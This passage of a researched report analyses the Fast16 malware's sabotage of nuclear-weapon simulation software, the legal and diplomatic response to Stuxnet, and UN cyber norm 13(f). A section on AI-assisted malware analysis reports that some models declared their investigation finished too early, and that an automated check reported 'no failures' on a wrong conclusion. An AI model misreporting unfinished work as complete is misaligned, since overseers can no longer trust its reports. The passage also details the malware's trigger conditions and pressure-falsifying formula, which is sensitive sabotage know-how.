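Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, identified the missing quantity as the density of the simulated material. Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified another, a similar program called AUTODYN. It sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of one of the two programs. Symantec's findings help explain some numbers that Reversemode had found in the code's settings but could not interpret. The 60 and 48 match two of the densities in Symantec's results, and 19.0 is close to the normal density of uranium in grams per cubic centimetre.

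In LS-DYNA, the main routine acted only if the user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives and a value the code monitored had risen to five times its starting level. It then waited until the material's density passed 30 g/cm³. According to Symantec, uranium gets that dense only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. A car crash simulation on an infected computer would therefore have given correct results.

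Above 30 g/cm³ the code reduced the pressure values. The reduction followed a straight line from 100 per cent of the true value at 30 g/cm³ to 1 per cent at 60:

share of true value shown = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30

Suppose the density has reached 33 g/cm³ and the correct pressure is 1,000 units. The share is 1 − 0.99 × 3/30, or 0.901, so the program reports 901 units. The share fell to 1 per cent only at the far end of the line, but a simulation's results were wrong well before that point. In AUTODYN the lowest share was between 8 and 42 per cent, depending on the version. A cruder routine cut its output to a tenth.

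It is harder to say what an engineer would have concluded. Symantec left open whether users saw false failures, false successes or merely odd results. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec's researchers and the physicist David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Kim Zetter that engineers saw too little pressure and decided that a design had failed when it might have worked. But the code could instead have made a design look better than it was. A simulation moves forward in small steps and uses the pressure at one step to calculate the next, so if the pressure is too low, the simulated metal resists too little. When Symantec modelled compression to 33 g/cm³ with the code running, the material was compressed more than it should have been.

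The engineers may well have noticed an anomaly. Albright thinks that a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent would not have looked unusual, but the reduction given by the formula passes 5 per cent at a density of about 31.5 g/cm³ and is close to 10 per cent at 33 g/cm³. Symantec adds that the code changed single outputs and left related ones alone, so an expert might have seen that the figures no longer agreed. But an anomaly would not necessarily have made the engineers suspect sabotage, especially in 2005, when they had little reason to think that someone had tampered with their software.

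### What remains inference

It is well established that Fast16 altered calculations in LS-DYNA, because two companies have examined the code and the program. The case for AUTODYN depends more on Symantec, because SentinelOne did not at first have the version it needed to check. The nuclear purpose is a strong inference from the choice of explosive models and the density threshold, because it is hard to think of a civilian calculation that meets both conditions. Symantec calls the nuclear purpose almost certain, but journalists have been more careful. A month after Symantec's findings, Fountain (2026) still used "may" in the title *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*.

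Iran is the most likely target, but the evidence is circumstantial. Albright points to the date, the focus on uranium and academic publications showing that both programs were in use in Iran at the time. He does not exclude North Korea or Syria. Symantec thanked his institute for its help, so the two are not independent sources on this point. The date also raises a difficulty, because the code was finished on 30 August 2005, if its timestamp is genuine, and an American intelligence assessment later concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German intelligence believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations in place of physical tests, which would have made the simulations an unusually valuable target for sabotage. Whichever view is correct, the attackers had to act on what they believed at the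 time.

The evidence about who wrote Fast16 begins with a 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed the names of drivers (low-level Windows components) that NSA hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could recognise other states' operations and avoid clashing with them. The entry for "fast16" read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zetter Zero Day reads this as a hint that the NSA or an ally made the code, and as a sign that somebody had used it. Both readings are reasonable, but the entry proves only that the NSA knew of a driver by that name and did not want its staff to bother with it. No government has been shown to have written Fast16.

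Fast16's effect is unknown. Analysts could at least debate Stuxnet's effect using inspectors' counts of centrifuges at Natanz, but no comparable record exists of failed simulations. The best clue is in Fast16's code, where Symantec noticed that the rules for one older version of the simulation software seem to have been added after those for a newer version. Perhaps the engineers blamed the newer version for their strange results and went back to the older one, and the attackers then added rules for it. That would mean the attackers had continuing intelligence on the engineers' work. Symantec presents this as anecdotal, and the attackers might simply have obtained the versions in that order.

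Albright expects that the code wasted time and damaged morale. He greatly doubts that a false result ever ended up in a real device and made it fail. In April, before anyone knew which calculations the code altered, SentinelLABS had raised the possibility of catastrophic damage. Albright's more modest account fits the later findings better.

### Antiy's objection

In late April, the Chinese security company Antiy published *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which praises SentinelOne's technical work but attacks the disclosure. SentinelOne announced its findings when talks in the Middle East had almost collapsed and a renewed American and Israeli war against Iran seemed possible. Antiy argues that, by describing a weapon older and stealthier than Stuxnet, SentinelOne was telling Iran that resistance was useless. Antiy also points to SentinelOne's growing income from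 US government contracts.

Antiy gives no evidence that any government chose the timing, and researchers usually present such discoveries at security conferences. But the disclosure could have the effect Antiy describes even if no government timed it. Zetter, who does not share Antiy's politics, also wrote that the revelations remind Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from digital sabotage.

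Antiy's chronology is better supported. SentinelLABS wrote that Fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but it counted from Fast16's build date to Stuxnet's discovery. The attackers registered internet domains for Stuxnet in November 2005 and had it inside Natanz by 2007. Like Antiy, Zetter treats the two as parts of one campaign, if the same states were behind both. Antiy's technical claims are less well supported. It took PKPM and MOHID to be deliberate targets and inferred a plan to weaken bridges, dams and water systems, but later analysis found that the rules matched those programs by accident. Antiy also described the changes as often too small to affect the first five digits of a result, while Symantec's formula changes the second digit almost at once.

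The company treats American authorship as fact, and so faults SentinelOne for not asking whether the operation broke international law. The question deserves an answer even if the author is unknown. On Ney's view of the law, a government could argue that corrupting a simulation broke no rule, as long as the operation was not coercive. That defence would be much harder to make for Stuxnet, because it broke rotors.

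### A precedent for attacks on computing

Fast16 is a closer precedent than Stuxnet for sabotage of data centres. Computers in a centrifuge plant only control the machinery that enriches uranium, while a simulation laboratory exists to produce calculations, as does a data centre that trains an AI model. An attacker who corrupts the calculations can waste months of work without touching the power supply or the cooling. SentinelLABS calls Fast16 a "harbinger" of sabotage against very expensive computing in fields such as advanced physics, cryptography and nuclear research.

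Nobody could use Fast16's old code on a modern data centre, because its driver does not run on Windows 7 or later and its rules fit only particular builds of particular programs. Building it also required knowledge of the software, the physics and the habits of the people using both. But its method of making a small change that looks like a disappointing result would still apply. The remedy that SentinelLABS proposes, checking the answer on a separate system, would be harder to apply. Repeating an engineering simulation on an isolated computer takes little computing power, but repeating a calculation that occupied a whole data centre for weeks may take nearly as much as the original.

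Fast16 also shows that a norm is of little use against an operation nobody has detected. Between 2005 and 2026 states negotiated the eleven norms, endorsed them and argued about their meaning, but no victim could cite them against Fast16, because a government cannot protest against, attribute or answer an attack it does not know about. It is unclear whether the victims know even now. Secrecy also limits the attacker, because governments that did not know about Fast16 cannot have accepted it by staying silent.

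### Could AI shorten the delay?

Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. Somebody uploaded a copy of Fast16 to VirusTotal in 2016 or 2017 (accounts differ), where almost every antivirus program classed it as harmless. Guerrero-Saade found it in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years. Few people can reverse-engineer such code, and their time is expensive.

AI has begun to change this. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a reprint of SentinelOne's account, Kamluk's original analysis took three weeks of full-time expert work. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as assistants, a less experienced analyst could do it in eight to ten hours. The same models failed alone. At best they classified Fast16 as a rootkit, a tool for hiding an intruder's presence, and went no further. Most human analysts had made the same mistake at first.

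In July 2026 SentinelOne published a harder test, in which newer models had to redo the investigation in eight stages without internet access. They first had to explain how the code worked. Later stages added copies of LS-DYNA, then PKPM and MOHID as false leads, parts of AUTODYN, and the conflicting public reports. GPT-5.5 never got past the first stage, although some of its runs lasted a day or two. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but tended to declare the work finished too early. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in each of its three runs.

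In one of those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found that some rules matched MOHID and PKPM as well as LS-DYNA, and proposed that Fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. It withdrew the idea after checking whether the matches added up to a working set of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but produced only fragments in the other two programs. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) counted two of six model families as having finished by September. It also mentions an automated check that missed an error, reporting "no failures" on a wrong conclusion.

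The test probably overstates how quickly AI would expose the next Fast16. The researchers already knew the answer, decided when the models would see each piece of evidence, and pointed out important blind spots. They also gave the models a file they knew was worth studying, whereas the real one had spent years among the enormous number of files on VirusTotal. AI should help with that problem too, by reducing the work of analysing each file so that analysts can examine more that look unremarkable. It would help much less with attribution. Researchers now understand how Fast16 works, but the case against any particular government still rests largely on one line in a stolen file.

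## How governments reacted to Stuxnet

Unlike Fast16, Stuxnet was in the news worldwide within a few years of its release. Yet few governments condemned it, and Iran took two years to tell the UN that the attack was illegal.

### From denial to complaint

In September 2010, Iran said that Stuxnet had infected the computers of staff at its Bushehr nuclear power plant, but not the plant itself. Common Dreams (2010) reported on 2 October that the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, had blamed Western "spy services".

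On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, confirmed that the code had been aimed at nuclear sites. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he claimed that Iran's young scientists had "stopped the virus at the very same spot they wanted to penetrate", and said the attempt had taken place more than a year earlier. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him. He said that Iran's enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges", but that Iranian experts had since dealt with the code. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus* called this the first Iranian admission that malicious code had affected the centrifuges.

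On the day Ahmadinejad spoke, attackers in Tehran killed the physicist Majid Shahriari and wounded his colleague Fereydoun Abbasi. Eleven days later, Iran's UN ambassador, Mohammad Khazaee, protested to the Secretary-General and the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2010). He blamed "certain quarters" that wanted to disrupt the nuclear programme and asked the Council to condemn the attacks as terrorism, but he did not mention malicious code.

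Iranian officials made accusations more freely in the press. In January 2011, after the *New York Times* reported that Israel had helped test the code, the chief nuclear negotiator, Saeed Jalili, said on American television that the United States was to blame. An Iranian ambassador quoted in AFP's *Cyber-attack did not affect Iran nuclear programme* (2011) insisted that neither sanctions nor viruses could stop enrichment. But Salehi, by then foreign minister, again did not mention Stuxnet when he addressed a UN meeting on nuclear safety that September, though he honoured the murdered scientists. The text of his speech is in the IAEA's *Communication du 26 septembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2011).

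This changed in September 2012, three months after the *New York Times* described the American and Israeli campaign in detail. Abbasi had recovered and now ran the Atomic Energy Organization. On 17 September he named Stuxnet before the IAEA's General Conference, but his complaint was mainly about the agency. Abbasi (2012), in *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi*, objected that its reports gave the number of centrifuges and the exact amount of enriched uranium, which let saboteurs judge how well their attacks had worked. He had asked the Director General in May to stop publishing such details, though he also cited the agency's reports as proof that the sabotage had failed. He hinted that inspectors were working with the saboteurs, because one had requested an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant the morning after somebody blew up its power lines.

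Salehi finally made a legal accusation on 28 September, when he told a UN meeting on nuclear terrorism that cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear facilities were a form of nuclear terrorism and a grave violation of the principles of the UN Charter. According to Ynetnews, he did not name Israel or the United States, but he wanted the Security Council to take action against any government that carried out such operations. In the Arms Control Law blog post *Did Stuxnet breach the UN Charter’s ‘Principles’?* (2012), the international lawyer Marco Roscini suggests that this may have been Iran's first explicit position on the legality of Stuxnet, at least in an international forum.

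Two diplomats at Iran's UN mission went further in February 2013. In The Christian Science Monitor's *View from Iran*, they quoted Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force, and gave Stuxnet as an example of American indifference to international law. They added that the Pentagon itself reserved the right to treat a cyberattack as an act of war. Iran made the general point officially that June, in a reply to the Secretary-General stating that states using ICTs must observe the bans on force and intervention (United Nations, 2013).

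Iran raised Stuxnet at the UN and the IAEA, but it seems never to have made a formal complaint to the Security Council about this attack alone. In April 2021 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote to the Secretary-General about sabotage of Iran's nuclear sites. In the Foreign Ministry's text of the letter, he called Stuxnet a joint American and Israeli operation. He cited three earlier UN documents for the killings of scientists but none for Stuxnet, which suggests that there was no separate complaint to cite. Iran also does not appear to have taken the matter to an international court.

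Iranian diplomats now readily mention Stuxnet. They accused the United States by name in a statement in Geneva, which Iran's Foreign Ministry published. When Albania blamed Iran for an attack on Albanian infrastructure, they replied in the ministry's *Letter Dated 16 June to the President of the UN Secretary General* that Iran was the main victim of such attacks, and cited Stuxnet.

### Russia and the non-aligned states

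On 26 January 2011 Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, compared Stuxnet to explosive mines that "could lead to a new Chernobyl", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Stuxnet Could Have Caused New Chernobyl* (2011). He was speaking of Iran's Bushehr reactor, which Russia had helped to build. He urged NATO to join Moscow in finding out who was responsible (Associated Press, 2011) and complained that the alliance was reluctant (The Hindu, *Stuxnet could have created Chernobyls*).

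Rogozin wrongly described centrifuges spinning out of control at Bushehr, which is a power station. The centrifuges were at Natanz, the only place where Stuxnet was built to do damage. His worry was not absurd, though, because engineers who find unknown code in a reactor's computers cannot tell at first that it is harmless. He demanded an inquiry but, in these reports, did not claim that anyone had broken international law.

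China, Russia and India had not applied the law on force to Stuxnet either, the American law professor Fidler wrote in *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?* (2011), nor had many developing countries that were vulnerable to the same kind of weapon. He cited no European protest. More than two years later, Roscini still saw no significant reaction outside Iran.

The closest thing to a collective protest came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries that Iran then chaired. Salehi spoke for both Iran and the movement at the September 2012 meeting. On the movement's behalf, he called any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a grave violation of international law and asked for a treaty against such attacks. The passages Ynetnews quoted did not mention computers. They would cover Stuxnet if Natanz counted as peaceful and if code that breaks centrifuges counted as an attack,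 but a government could support the statement without accepting either premise.

### How lawyers classified the attack

Lawyers spoke much more openly. In 2009, before anyone discovered Stuxnet, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn started a project to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, traces the decision to start it to the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. About 20 scholars and practitioners spent three years on the resulting *Tallinn Manual* (2013). They held that a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

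Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that, by that test, the experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force. They disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack, and therefore whether Iran could lawfully have responded with force. Roscini agreed that Stuxnet was an act of force if it broke centrifuges, but did not think it amounted to an armed attack.

Fidler considered the means used, the damage, its extent and duration, the attackers' intent and the political context, and found it plausible to call Stuxnet a use of force, an armed attack and even aggression. He set this conclusion aside because governments had not behaved as though it were true. Foltz, in *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber “Use-of-Force” Debate*, noted that under the various legal tests, a cyber operation that causes physical damage will almost always count as force. But he doubted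 that anyone could say in advance which criteria governments would apply.

James Lewis, an analyst at a Washington think tank, disagreed most sharply, telling the newspaper that the manual's drafters were "writing way ahead of practice". He said that a cyberattack will not generally be an act of force, and that this was why Estonia had not invoked NATO's mutual defence clause in 2007. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) also argues that sabotage may involve force without being an act of war. Estonia is a poor comparison, though, because the attackers there knocked websites and networks offline, while Stuxnet's makers set out to break machines. Lewis's point about practice is harder to answer, because Schmitt himself said that "States make law, not scholars", and the manual was not NATO policy.

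If Stuxnet was a use of force, the states behind it would need an excuse, and Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, found none. They might argue that they were taking countermeasures against Iran's own illegal conduct. Iran had disobeyed Security Council resolutions requiring it to suspend enrichment, and it may have broken other obligations. But only a state injured by a breach clearly has a right to take countermeasures. Iran owed compliance with the resolutions to all UN members, so neither the United States nor Israel was specially affected. Israel was also not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The attackers had given Iran no notice, and countermeasures may not involve force even when they are otherwise justified.

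Roscini argues that self-defence does not justify Stuxnet either, because making a nuclear weapon is not an armed attack. For self-defence to apply, Iran would have had to use such a weapon or be about to use one.

Roscini also considered whether the law should be more lenient towards cyberattacks than towards bombing. The legal scholar Romana Sadurska had argued in 1988 that governments tolerate some threats of force because threats do less harm than force itself, and similar reasoning might excuse a cyberattack that kills no one and prevents the spread of nuclear weapons. Roscini rejected the analogy because the International Court of Justice had ruled in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal if the use of force itself would be. He concluded that the law has no special rules for attacks that use digital means or aim to prevent proliferation, though he accepted that it might develop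 them.

His case is convincing, but it depends heavily on the broken centrifuges, which no inspector traced to the code. If Stuxnet did not amount to force, it could still have been unlawful intervention, and the arguments about Iran's breaches and who may respond to them would then matter again.

### Iran's alleged revenge

A state limited to measures short of force still has options. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (2013) proposed that Iran seize American and Israeli ships. The seizures would compensate Iran for the damage and press both countries to stop their unlawful acts, and Iran could end the seizures as soon as they complied. The post argued that such seizures would not be uses of force, which is doubtful because taking over a merchant ship usually requires armed men.

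Iran is also accused of acting less openly. In the summer of 2012, hackers destroyed the data on 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Harrison (2013) wrote in *Rules of Engagement, the Cybercrime Edition* that Iranian hackers were the likely culprits. Starting that September, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. In 2016, US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks.

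Two Iranian diplomats wrote in a February 2013 article that Iran had never conducted a cyberattack that would entitle another country to respond in kind, and had never retaliated for the attacks against it. But they warned that American behaviour could provoke "other countries" into countermeasures.

If Iran was responsible, Stuxnet was probably only part of the motive. The attacks came soon after the *New York Times* report of June 2012, which fits revenge for Stuxnet. But the diplomats also complained of cyberattacks on Iran's oil terminals, and Abbasi had denounced new sanctions on banking and oil transactions in his speech to the IAEA. The targets, an oil company and a group of banks, match those grievances more closely than they match the damage to Iran's centrifuges.

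Iran also could not easily have defended these attacks as countermeasures. A state may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it, and nobody suspected Saudi Arabia of making Stuxnet. Iran would also have had to admit its part in the attacks and state its complaint. By denying involvement, it avoided the risk of retaliation but gave up the chance to show what it thought the law allowed.

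### Why so few governments protested

Iran's early silence about Stuxnet is easier to explain than other governments' because it can be compared with Iran's response to the killing of its nuclear scientists. By December 2010, both Stuxnet and the killings had hit Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had complained to the Security Council only about the killings. Doubt about who was responsible cannot explain the difference, because Khazaee named no state in that complaint and could have done the same in one about Stuxnet. Iran's violation of the Council's resolutions cannot explain it either, because that was no less embarrassing when Iran complained about the killings.

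The attack in Tehran also differed from Stuxnet in that it killed someone and happened in public, while the damage at Natanz was hidden underground. The Fordow episode helps a little in separating the effects of these two differences. In September 2012 Abbasi complained about the explosion on the power lines without mentioning any casualties, so Iran did not protest only when people died. But by then it was also complaining about Stuxnet. A better test would be a secret operation that killed people, or a public one from the same months of 2010 that did not.

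A wish to hide damage best fits the sequence of Iranian statements. Officials denied any harm until inspectors' reports made the denials hard to believe, then admitted as little as possible. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) suspected that Iran might be inclined to deny being a victim, and Abbasi's plea for vaguer inspection reports also supports this explanation. However, Morton, in *Stuxnet, Flame, and Duqu*, considers Ahmadinejad's admission out of character for such a secretive government. Natanz also had its full number of centrifuges again by February 2011, yet Salehi still did not mention the code at the UN that September.

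Iran's initial response may have made it difficult to complain later. The American analyst Libicki observed that calling Stuxnet an act of war after months of silence and denials would have been "quite a volte-face". The *New York Times* report gave Iran a reason to change its account, and its officials did so within four months. Records of their discussions in 2010 could show whether anyone had proposed a complaint earlier and why others objected.

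Doubt about who was responsible is a natural explanation for why other governments protested so little, and Roscini gives it some weight. It implies that protests should have increased after June 2012, when anonymous officials discussed Stuxnet's origins with a newspaper. Fidler (2012), in *Stuxnet's origins decoded*, wrote that the newspaper's report had confirmed what many people suspected, but no wave of condemnation followed. Anonymous statements are not an official admission, however. When Israel openly bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. That contrast suggests that openly taking responsibility matters, although the raid also differed from Stuxnet in killing people and using aircraft.

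Libicki, by contrast, used the Iraqi case to argue that a victim may stay quiet simply because it has no good reply. Iraq only complained, and Syria did not respond when its suspected reactor was bombed in 2007, though neither doubted who was responsible. Estonia's experience would not have encouraged Iran to make a legal case either. According to Fidler, Estonia claimed in 2007 that it had suffered an armed attack, but Russia and Estonia's NATO allies rejected that description.

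Some governments may have been relieved by Stuxnet. Roscini thought that many states in the region were not unhappy to see Iran's programme delayed. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, by Farwell and Rohozinski, suggested in a passage he quotes that code could slow the programme without the civilian casualties likely in an air strike. Such relief is plausible but nearly impossible to confirm from public statements, because a government would be unlikely to announce it. Diplomatic papers that weigh Stuxnet against a bombing campaign would support the idea. It would be weakened if a government that feared war with Iran still condemned the code. Rogozin's warning comes close to such a condemnation, since he spoke of a nuclear disaster and not of a war avoided.

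Iran's defiance of the Security Council probably reduced other governments' sympathy for it. Governments that wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium at Natanz had little reason to defend the plant's right to operate undisturbed. Comparing these reactions with reactions to similar sabotage at a plant whose owner had obeyed the Council would test this, but there was no such case in these years.

Fidler's explanation was that the major cyber powers wanted to keep the option of such attacks for themselves, and so preferred a high threshold for calling a cyber operation a use of force. As a rough test, if he is right, states able to build such weapons should have stayed quiet and states that could only suffer from them should have objected. The powerful states mostly did stay quiet, but Fidler noted that vulnerable developing countries did too, so his explanation covers only some of the silence.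 Internal legal advice warning a government against limiting its own operations would be much stronger evidence for his explanation than the silence is.

Roscini adds that the Arab Spring distracted governments, but the uprisings began only in December 2010, so they can hardly explain the muted response that autumn. A simpler explanation for most governments is probably that the attack had not done them any significant harm.

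### Did silence amount to acceptance?

Fidler wrote that international lawyers generally treat silence as acquiescence, and that governments' silence about Stuxnet suggested they did not think it had triggered the rules on force. He believed that states were creating new rules for cyber operations that would allow them more freedom than existing law did. If so, a state could break another state's machines with code without triggering the rules on force, even though breaking them with explosives would trigger those rules.

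He published this in the summer of 2011 and noted that Iran had not denounced the attack as illegal. Salehi did so a year later. Roscini therefore replies that Stuxnet did meet with a reaction, and that silence could not have been acquiescence anyway, because no state had admitted the attack or offered a legal justification that other governments could accept or reject.

The International Law Commission's three conditions lead to much the same answer. Governments knew about the code by late 2010 and had years in which to comment. How much they knew about the attackers and the damage is much less certain. The last condition is that the circumstances called for a response. For nearly every government they did not, because the infections outside Iran were only a nuisance. Only Iran had a clear reason to protest, and it eventually did.

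Iran's protest was weaker than it could have been. At the UN, Salehi referred to the Charter's "principles" but did not use the word "force", and the diplomats who quoted Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on force, did so in a newspaper. According to one of the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, it is generally understood that no state has yet claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban. Iran came close enough to such a claim to make that debatable, but it never made the claim to the Security Council.

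Fidler's argument is still partly right. Lawyers who call Stuxnet a use of force can cite the text of the UN Charter and the damage the worm caused, but hardly any government besides Iran has supported them. That lack of support matters when a government's advisers are estimating how others would react to a similar attack, but it matters less to the law. Ney argued that silence about ordinary intrusions shows that states have not agreed on a new prohibition. Force, however, has been prohibited since 1945, so silence about Stuxnet would have to create an exception. A handful of governments avoided the subject for mixed reasons, which is poor evidence that they meant to create one.

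## The UN norm: its wording and how states read it

When Iran's diplomats called Stuxnet illegal, they could cite only general rules such as the UN Charter's ban on force. In 2015, five years after Stuxnet was discovered, experts from 20 governments, including the United States and Israel, agreed on norm 13(f), a one-sentence rule written for attacks of this kind. Governments have repeatedly endorsed it since, but they read it differently, and on one reading it prohibits only acts that were already illegal.

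### From the expert reports to a permanent forum

The UN has discussed ICT security since 1998. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of the Group of Governmental Experts since 2004. The group's 2010 report, which appeared a few weeks after Stuxnet was discovered, recommended that states discuss norms. Its 2013 report added that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of ICTs.

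The United States pressed for a rule on critical infrastructure. In a speech in Seoul in May 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry said that no country should conduct or knowingly support online activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impedes its use. The experts adopted very similar wording that summer, but they added an important condition missing from Kerry's sentence, that the activity be "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law. They negotiated in private, and their report does not record who wanted this condition.

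The General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms in a consensus resolution, as ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) recounts. That consensus soon weakened, and another expert group ended in 2017 without a report. In 2018, over Western opposition, the Assembly adopted a Russian draft, resolution 73/27, with its own list of rules. The Assembly also created the first of two Open-Ended Working Groups.

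That working group and a final group of experts both reported in 2021. The experts wrote guidance, which the EU and Canada still use, on each of the eleven norms. The working group repeated norm 13(f) among its recommendations and, because of the pandemic, stressed the protection of hospitals. It also stated that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything international law allows, which strongly affects how to read 13(f).

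A second working group met from 2021 until July 2025, and its final report satisfied neither side. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* found that negotiators had weakened the language on carrying out the norms. Digital Watch reported that Russia and its partners were disappointed about the balance between carrying out old norms and developing new ones. But the group agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, whose full title, according to ORF America, combines competing Russian and French proposals.

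At the mechanism's first session, in March 2026, states could not agree on an agenda. CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles* reports that Russia, Iran, China and Belarus also objected to letting the chair choose who would lead the mechanism's two thematic groups. The first full plenary, from 20 to 24 July, adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, one will address specific security challenges, and the other will help states build the skills and institutions they need.

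Critical infrastructure is a likely first topic. South Korea and Germany proposed it in July, along with ransomware, malicious code that locks a victim's data until someone pays. In *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, the think tank interface had suggested it for the group's first two years. China did not object to the subject, but it rejected any procedure in which the chair picks topics because they seem to have more support, according to the United Nations transcript of the July meeting. The mechanism decides everything by consensus, so a single government can block a change to the norms.

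### The text

Norm 13(f) begins "A State", and the left-hand column of this table gives the rest in order, from Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F*.

| Words of the norm | What they decide |
|---|---|
| "should not conduct or knowingly support" | Whose activity counts |
| "ICT activity contrary to its obligations under international law" | Whether lawful activity is exempt |
| "that intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | Which harm counts, and with what purpose |
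| "or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure" | Whether harm without damage counts |
| "to provide services to the public" | Whether the facility must serve the public |

The July plenary is the most recent evidence of how governments understand these words. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, covers a debate on the norms in which more than 30 delegations spoke. None explained what it understood by "knowingly" or "intentionally". Their views show mainly in the cases they mentioned and in the words they left out when they restated the norm.

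### "Conduct or knowingly support"

A state conducts an operation when its own agencies carry it out. The words "knowingly support" extend the norm to help that a state gives outsiders. They cover a ministry that pays hackers to shut down a foreign port or lends them servers for the purpose, but not one that rents out the same servers without knowing what they are for. They probably do not cover a police force that knows about the hackers and leaves them alone, because tolerating a crime is different from supporting it.

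Another of the eleven norms says that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. In July, Ukraine cited norm 13(f) for Russian attacks on its energy and telecommunications networks, and the norm on territory for ransomware gangs that it said work undisturbed in Russia. Russia replied that Ukraine shelters hackers who act with its government's support, and that Ukrainian officials have boasted of attacks on Russia. The two governments disagree about the facts, but neither offered a definition of support that the other rejected.

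The norm reaches further here than the usual legal test for attribution. Under that test, a private group's acts count as a state's own only if the state instructs, directs or controls the group. Support without that control can still be unlawful in itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the ban on force by arming and training rebels in Nicaragua, although it had not exercised enough control over them to be responsible for everything they did. A government that equips hackers for an attack on a power grid could be in a similar position.

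### "Contrary to its obligations under international law"

If a state's hackers froze another country's railway ticketing system for a day, without damaging anything or making any demands, norm 13(f) would cover the act only if it already violated international law.

On a narrow reading, the norm applies only to operations that break some other rule of international law. A lawyer who agrees with Ney that no general rule forbids unauthorised intrusions may conclude that freezing the ticketing system broke no such rule and so did not breach the norm. Britain told the plenary that states have a right to use cyber capabilities within the limits of international law. Costa Rica interprets those limits more strictly. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on law, it said that an operation can be legally significant when it causes a loss of functionality, even without physical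 damage. On that view, the same attack could well be unlawful and so fall under the norm.

The narrow reading therefore gives the norm a different scope for each government, depending on how much existing law the government thinks applies to cyberspace. Russia, Cuba and Venezuela want a treaty, yet because they deny that existing law applies there automatically, norm 13(f) on this reading prohibits less for them than for states that accept more of that law.

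On a broad reading, the reference to international law is a reminder that damaging another country's critical infrastructure is already unlawful, so the norm covers all such damage. Many summaries seem to assume this reading. When Ukraine restated the norm in July, it left out the reference to law, as did Vanuatu. The EU said that states should not use tools such as ransomware to disrupt critical infrastructure. Costa Rica called such infrastructure an area that states must refrain from targeting. The speakers may have left out the reference only to save time, but the omission makes the norm sound much stricter than its text.

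The broad reading works fairly well for physical sabotage in peacetime but fails where the law makes exceptions. In a war, an army may attack a power station that supplies enemy forces if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A victim of an unlawful act may take countermeasures. Pakistan told the plenary that health care, energy and water must stay off limits in both peace and conflict. It asked for clear commitments to that effect, which suggests that norm 13(f) does not already contain them.

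The 2021 statement also favours the narrow reading. States agreed by consensus that norms do not seek to limit or prohibit conduct that is otherwise consistent with international law. A government that reads 13(f) as a complete ban has to reconcile that reading with both the norm's wording and the later agreement about all the norms.

### What the norm then adds

If the narrow reading is right, norm 13(f) turns no lawful attack into a forbidden one. It still does some work.

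The norm gives states that disagree about the law a shared way to describe what they condemn. A government can object to an attack on a hospital under the norm without settling whether the attack violated sovereignty, amounted to intervention or was a use of force, though it still has to believe that the attack broke some rule. Switzerland told the plenary that the norms allow the international community to assess what states do, and the Netherlands said that they create a degree of mutual expectation although they are not binding.

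As Digital Watch summarises it, the 2021 guidance also says that states should adopt policies and legislation to ensure that the ICT activities they conduct or support do not harm critical infrastructure or essential public services in other states. General international law does not spell out this requirement. A military planner might have to check a target against such a policy before an operation. This matters because the check, unlike a protest, takes place before any damage is done.

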